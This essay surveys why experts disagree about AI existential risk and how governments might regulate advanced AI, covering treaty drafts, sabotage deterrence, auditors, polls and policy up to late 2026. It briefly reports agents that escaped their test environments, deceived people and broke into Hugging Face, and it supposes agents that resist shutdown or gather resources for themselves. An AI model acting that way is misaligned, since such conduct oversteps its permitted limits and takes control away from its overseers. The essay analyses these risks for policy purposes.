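In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the exact steps at which optimists and pessimists diverge. They used transcripts of 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, in which scientists and executives discuss technology at length. Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. Two models did each task independently and a third combined their answers. Human coders checked the results for 30 speakers.

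The models sorted the premises into five types: definitions, facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker gave 9,182 pairs. In 7,526 of them (82%), the two conclusions were incompatible. The models then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain if the others were settled.

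| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The two sides mostly accept the same facts and agree that extinction would be terrible, but they disagree about what will happen and what would cause it. Koçak and colleagues illustrate this by comparing LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.99%. LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. He also expects well-behaved AI systems to protect people from bad ones, much as spam filters protect them from spam. Yampolskiy thinks no one can ever guarantee the safety of a system that keeps modifying itself, and that people would get no second chance after a failure. The two disagree on seven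 points, but would resolve four of them if they agreed about how gradually AI will improve.

The most common pessimistic argument among all the guests, made by 12 of them, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that had no place for people. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten, was that there was no credible path to superintelligence in the near term. The podcasts date from 2018 to 2026, so some of those ten might no longer say this. Guests on one show are also not a representative sample of experts, and models can misread what a speaker left unsaid.

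Amadori and colleagues find a different division, among people who all expect superintelligence soon. Those who hold the "extinction doctrine" think nobody will be able to control it. Those who hold the "dominance doctrine" think its builders will be able to, and that the first country to build it could overpower all the others. So even if everyone agreed on how soon superintelligence will arrive, they could still disagree about whether anyone can control it.

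Discussion alone doesn't settle the disagreement either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, 11 concerned experts and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, read, debated online and talked by video over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that even these small changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

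The sceptics and the concerned group could each summarise the other's case well, so they had not simply misunderstood one another. Both groups also thought that AI able to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields would probably exist by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics began by observing that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group began with the second species argument, noting that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

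The sceptics' and the concerned group's forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30%, and the concerned group 40%, for a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. Many sceptics therefore differed from the concerned group mainly about when the danger would come.

### What would change their minds?

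A decade without catastrophe would do little to settle the disagreement. Suppose one person puts the chance of catastrophe in the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. The first would give a safe decade a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so a safe decade would be only slight evidence for the second estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to find questions, mostly with answers by 2030, that would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would worry more if it could, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theory. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without such abilities. But participants expected one of the strongest questions to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between the groups by only 1.2 points,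 or about 5%.

Part of the evidence the sceptics asked for arrived in 2026, when agents escaped their test environments and deceived people. A sceptic can reasonably answer that the agents were pursuing test scores and that OpenAI stopped them. Sceptics would find it much harder to dismiss an agent that gathered money and computing power for itself over several months, or one that kept running after its developer had tried to shut it down. They also said that new lethal technologies would change their views. A severe test of Narayanan and Kapoor's position would be whether hospitals, armies and power companies hand over critical decisions to AI within a few years instead of decades.

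The concerned group cared most about alignment research. They would have reason to worry less if researchers could reliably detect hidden aims, or if more capable models misbehaved less even when nothing suggested they were being watched. Slower AI progress would be another reason to worry less. If METR found that the recent acceleration at Anthropic had faded as the easy ideas ran out, Christiano's first reason for expecting trouble within three years would be much weaker.

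Someone who accepts Carlsmith's figures can use them to work out how much such evidence should change their estimate of the risk. If alignment proved easy, his main route to catastrophe would disappear. If his first three premises came true instead, multiplying the remaining probabilities would give a risk of about 25%. If AI systems seeking power then caused a trillion dollars of damage, the risk would rise to 38%.

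People's estimates of the risk depend partly on what their peers believe. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

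## Who could govern a technology that rivals its governors?

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before experts agree on how dangerous it is. They did the same with drugs and aircraft, licensing them while scientists still argued about the hazards and tightening the rules after accidents. That approach works if officials can understand the product and accidents are small enough to learn from, but very capable AI might meet neither condition.

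### Why AI is hard to regulate

Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories hold most of the insight into their models' strengths and weaknesses, so governments need them as partners even as the laboratories come to rival governments in power. An official who wanted to check a claim about an unreleased model would need the company's help. The company may also be wrong, as OpenAI's leaders were in early July 2026, when they didn't realise what their agents were doing.

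Legislation is slow. When the European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, the draft had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, which was released 19 months later. Legislators added some, which began to apply in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months, as it has on METR's original tests, it would double 13 times in 52 months, growing about 8,000-fold.

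Penalties may not work either. A fine can't deter a machine that has no money, and the threat of shutdown may not deter a misaligned machine that already expects it. The law can punish the owner instead, but only up to what the owner has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the company can lose at most its own $1 trillion, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. Other people bear the remaining 99% of the expected damage without having been asked.

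If one AI developer gets far enough ahead, there could be no one able to enforce the law against it. Automated research might turn a head start of a few months into an enormous gap in ability. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of this gap matters more than who reaches a particular threshold first. China would probably remain a great power if its AI always stayed nearly as good as America's, even if America reached superintelligence a week earlier. By the same reasoning, a government has most to fear from a company whose private systems are far better than anything the government's police, courts and army can use.

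### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Governments have kept some control over nuclear weapons for eighty years. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Treaties and inspections helped, and so did physics, since enriching uranium takes large plants and seismometers can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away.

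Advanced chips are AI's partial equivalent of enriched uranium. They are expensive, few companies can make them, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. According to Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in a chapter of a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the comparison starts to fail with inspection. An inspector at an enrichment plant can measure whether the uranium suits a power station or a bomb without learning much about the country's economy. Civilian and military AI are often the same software on the same chips, so to tell them apart, an inspector would have to look at what companies and armies most want to hide.

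Vaynman and Volpe suggest a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware or watermarks that inspectors could verify. Companies would join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from profitable markets. This might ease an arms race, but it would do little about loss of control, which can begin in a civilian system, as it did when agents taking a test broke into Hugging Face.

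Biological weapons are a less comforting and perhaps closer precedent. The 1972 convention that bans them has no inspectors, partly because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

A trained model is also a file, so a thief can copy it, which is not possible with a stolen warhead. Countries gave up little by limiting their warheads, but limiting AI could mean giving up profits and new medicines.

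AI is easier to govern than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a country that builds a machine it can't control endangers itself, while a country that builds a bomb usually feels safer. Rivals who believed this would each have a selfish reason to stop, even if they didn't trust each other. If they think they can control the machine, they lose that reason and are back in an ordinary arms race.

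### Power in the hands of a few people

Keeping AI under human control doesn't settle which humans control it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats the concentration of power as a separate challenge from AI takeover, because it could happen even if AI systems obey perfectly. MIRI's researchers, who mostly worry about AI that doesn't obey, estimate that if a private company built an aligned superintelligence today, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

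Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, lost a war or lost the army's support. AI could make a regime less vulnerable to all three. An AI administration could keep carrying out a dead ruler's instructions, a group that ruled the whole world would have no foreign enemy to defeat it, and machine soldiers would not desert. If such a regime never ended, it would meet the definition of an existential catastrophe, even if every machine had obeyed its orders.

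Some precautions against an AI takeover would make it easier for companies or governments to abuse their power. Regulators can watch three licensed developers more easily than three hundred, but each of the three would be far more powerful. Secure, isolated laboratories make it harder for an AI to escape, but also harder for outsiders to learn what its owners are doing. A government that tracks chips and interviews researchers to prevent a secret superintelligence could use the same powers against its critics.

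An AI that always follows instructions will not rebel, but it will help with a coup if the person instructing it wants one. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, but it would then sometimes resist the people in charge, which is what those worried about an AI takeover want to avoid. GovAI's September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion recommends ensuring that AI follows the law, and giving citizens and every branch of government the means to detect and contest its misuse. These measures would help against a general or an executive who broke the law, but not against a leader who could rewrite it.

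### Prohibition until safety is shown

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, which announced a public statement against building superintelligence. The institute asks for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and well-known figures from the political left and right, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

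The statement puts the burden of proof on developers, as drug regulation does. But a drug company knows which trials it must run, while there is no agreed test for a safe superintelligence. Experts changed their minds very little in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, so they might never reach a consensus, and the ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. The statement also does not cover enforcement.

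MIRI's researchers tried to fill that gap a month later. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

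Under the draft, coalition authorities would have to approve and monitor any training run that used more than 10²² arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the higher limit. Nobody could keep chips with more total computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored building. The H100 is an Nvidia chip released in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, those 16 chips would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the higher one.

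Limits on computing power would not be enough by themselves, because better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this amount falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and could then escape monitoring. Their draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. They are "not excited" about restricting research but see no alternative, since home computers would otherwise eventually become dangerous. They think the ban could be verified because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research.

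Under the draft, countries would first sanction violators and could then escalate to disrupting a project by other means. The restrictions might last decades, and during that time people could die of diseases that better AI could have cured. Scher and colleagues accept most of these drawbacks. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify them, and that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. They acknowledge that the political will did not exist in 2025 and propose starting with transparency measures.

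The treaty's proponents respond to the charge of authoritarianism by arguing that the present course is more dangerous, because it could put superintelligence in the hands of a few people. That is a fair comparison if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, the treaty would create a lasting surveillance system, led by a council of two governments, to prevent something that was not imminent.

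*AI 2040*, a scenario by Larsen, Dean and colleagues from the AI Futures Project, also calls for a long delay but takes nearly the opposite view of research. In the scenario, the world postpones superintelligence until 2040, publishes all AI research and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each can destroy the other's AI hardware. Open research makes a private seizure of power harder because no one has secret methods. But it also makes AI methods available to anyone outside the agreement, which Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

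### Auditors, speed limits and verified pacing

The September 2026 paper on the intelligence explosion calls for governments to place auditors inside AI companies and to require reports on how much research AI is doing, how fast models are improving and which high-stakes decisions AI takes part in. It does not call for an immediate halt. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that the paper's authors, who include senior scientists at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, wrote in a personal capacity.

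American regulators already keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, where they can ask for documents and talk to staff. Finding a problem doesn't guarantee action, though. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them before it collapsed in March 2023. An auditor at an AI company might have weeks to act instead of months, and would rely on the company for most technical explanations. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, doubts that anyone can slow the AI race and looks instead for oversight that doesn't depend on the industry's permission.

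Besides inspection, GovAI's list includes safety requirements that a company must meet before continuing, a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, isolated networks for AI research and the means to shut down dangerous experiments. A speed limit would give people time without stopping progress, which makes it easier to accept than a ban. But the speed is hard to measure. METR's figures for the speed-up at Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. If the law allowed a speed-up of no more than 2, the same company could be well within the limit or far over it. A regulator could set a stricter limit to be safe, but a company would then have good grounds to challenge a fine in court.

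The paper also recommends international agreements that would let each country slow down without fear of falling behind. *Pacing the Frontier*, now backed by 1,386 employees, says the tools for this don't yet exist. IFP, a US think tank, separates its case into three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone can accept the danger and still reject the response, for instance because they expect China to cheat. IFP recommends that countries' national AI institutes work together on verification, which would be useful preparation even for governments that have not decided whether to slow down. Preparing late could be dangerous, since the September paper warns, "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close."

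### Threats of sabotage

If countries can't agree to slow down, the threat of sabotage might make them do so. Hendrycks proposed this in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. Suppose a country sees that its rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival loses control of it, everyone is in danger, and if the rival keeps control, it may dominate everyone else. Either way, the country has a reason to sabotage the project first, by quietly corrupting a training run or bombing a data centre. Knowing this, the rival should not try to build it. The three call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

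In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND strategist Mazarr argues that MAIM's threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to gain from striking first, because the other could always retaliate, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first.

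They would also have to know when to strike. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the kind of mutual observation the proposal describes could undermine stability. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a rival makes a real bid for dominance in 5% of years. Spies detect 90% of real bids, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. Real bids then produce an alarm in 4.5% of all years and false alarms occur in 9.5%, so about two alarms in three are false. A country that acted on every alarm would usually attack a rival that had made no such bid.

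Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) insist that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, superpowers will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone adopts such threats as policy, and the sensible course is to make the threats predictable. Researchers at GovAI also want governments to clarify how deterrence would work around an intelligence explosion, to avoid accidental escalation. But Mazarr finds little sign that leaders in either country see such a moment approaching.

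A country that fell behind might have less to fear than MAIM's proponents assume. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that superior AI would not make it safe to invade a country with nuclear weapons. Nobody could rehearse a perfect first strike, and the defender could use decoys or move its missiles unpredictably. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy makes a similar point about a strike that is 95% effective. China has at least 600 warheads, so it would have about 30 left, enough to destroy many of the attacker's cities. This is good evidence against a quick conquest, but leaders might panic anyway, and Karl Mueller stresses in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe.

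Mazarr instead proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes and protect themselves by hardening, hiding and dispersing their data centres. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, which would leave time for this. METR's findings at Anthropic give some reason to doubt that assumption. Hidden, dispersed data centres would also be much harder for treaty inspectors to find, so a country that followed Mazarr's advice would make MIRI's treaty less practical.

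### Keeping options open

RAND published a strategy in September 2026 for a government that doesn't know which of these arguments to believe. In his newsletter, *Import AI 473*, Clark (2026) describes it as a plan to prepare now so that the government can choose later. The United States would build systems to monitor AI at home and abroad, develop ways to verify agreements, modernise its security agencies and write emergency plans. RAND identifies five uncertainties that should determine what the government does next.

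| Uncertainty | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits? | Buy time and build defences | Faster development looks better |
| Can people and AI reach a stable coexistence? | Build and deploy advanced AI | Restrain or suppress its development |
| Can countries cooperate on restraint? | Negotiate limits | Restraint requires coercion |
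| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | Acting alone may make sense | No country can dictate terms |
| Can a country suppress other countries' AI programmes? | Deterrence becomes possible | Reckless developers can press ahead |

The possible next steps range from an all-out race to a verified global halt. RAND's proposed last resort is a set of remote, self-sufficient settlements that could survive attacks by AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), another RAND proposal, focuses on avoiding strategic disaster and keeping long-term options open. Like the settlements, it does not rely on either winning the race or slowing it.

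This is sensible under uncertainty, since verification tools and emergency plans would be useful in almost any future. But Scher and colleagues point out that every year of delay spreads more chips around the world and gives governments more reason to build secret facilities. A government that kept waiting for better evidence could lose the option of a verified halt without deciding against it. The strategy also needs money, and Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the United States is mostly accelerating. He compares this to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

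### What governments had done by December 2026

President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" in September 2026, the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the *Washington Examiner*. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Then on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The task force might give the government more of the knowledge it lacks, but none of these statements requires a company to slow down or let an auditor in.

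American states have gone further. In September 2025, California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law in December. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts that Trump issued an executive order against state regulation of AI that month, after Congress had declined to forbid such regulation.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control, and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in May 2025 that she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following year. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, to help businesses. The table compares the thresholds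 in these laws with those in MIRI's draft.

| Operations used in training | What the rule does |
|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft requires approval and monitoring |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft prohibits the training run |
| 10²⁵ | The EU presumes that the model poses systemic risks |
| 10²⁶ | California's rules for frontier developers begin to apply |

MIRI's ban would therefore start at a tenth of the model size at which the EU requires developers to manage such risks, and at a hundredth of the size at which California's law applies. Neither law bans models because of their size.

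China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up work on AI laws and set safety standards covering a system's whole life cycle, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought neither Beijing nor Washington was worried enough to stop. The *Qiushi* essay doesn't set policy, but it suggests that Chinese officials can now discuss the danger openly.

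The two governments have also begun to talk. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control", as the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. An unwritten promise can still build trust, but neither side can check whether the other is keeping it.

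The UN General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. A month later, more than 200 prominent people used the Assembly's annual meeting to call for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. The panel and dialogue can inform governments but can't bind them. They do give a voice to the many countries that would have no seat on MIRI's two-member council but would share the consequences of its decisions.

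### What the public wants

Americans are more cautious than their government. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

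The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025. About 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development, according to a comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). The institute was campaigning for a ban, and the question didn't mention the possible downsides of a delay. People who want development to wait may also care much more about prices or healthcare when they vote.

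In a 32-country survey that Ipsos published in 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited and less nervous about AI than people in Europe and North America. A treaty would therefore need support from countries whose citizens see more to gain from AI and less to fear.

### Does talk of superintelligence serve the companies?

Some critics think this debate helps the wrong people. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay, O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, observes that the loudest warnings come from people building the technology, and calls superintelligence more "a strategy for power" than a warning. Executives who say that AI could end humanity, and that only responsible companies should build it, make themselves seem indispensable. They can then ask for huge investments and light regulation, and argue that any delay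 would help a less careful rival.

In his view, the talk also distracts from people whom AI already harms. He says that software dictates the movements of warehouse workers, and that content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, suffer psychological trauma from the material they screen. He complains that the strictest duties in a 2023 US order on AI applied to large future models, while protections for workers fell behind. As evidence that profit comes first, he cites Altman's return to OpenAI. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023 over doubts about his candour, but he was soon back after employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them.

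Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, is suspicious for a different reason, pointing out that definitions of AGI range from human-level intelligence to a new form of life. The lack of an agreed definition makes AGI easier for companies to promise and harder for regulators to write laws about.

O'Sullivan's account of the companies' incentives is plausible, but a warning can benefit the person giving it and still be true. The idea is also much older than the companies. O'Sullivan himself traces it to the 1950s and 1960s, when Good had no AI investments to promote. Several of today's most worried researchers, including Bengio, want governments to restrict the industry, and a ban on superintelligence would destroy much of the value that investors see in it. The essay also predates the break-in at Hugging Face, which makes it harder to call loss of control purely hypothetical,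 even if superintelligence still is.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments testing the claim that warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, some of whom read that AI could cause a catastrophe. Reading this made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. That answers the claim about the public, but it doesn't show how legislators divide their limited time or where foundations spend their money.

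The two camps also want some of the same laws. Like the people he criticises, O'Sullivan suggests that developers should have to demonstrate safety before deployment and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. He would also give citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses of AI and put key computing power under public or cooperative ownership. Those additions could help with a problem that MIRI's treaty leaves largely unsolved, because they would give more people a say in what AI is for.
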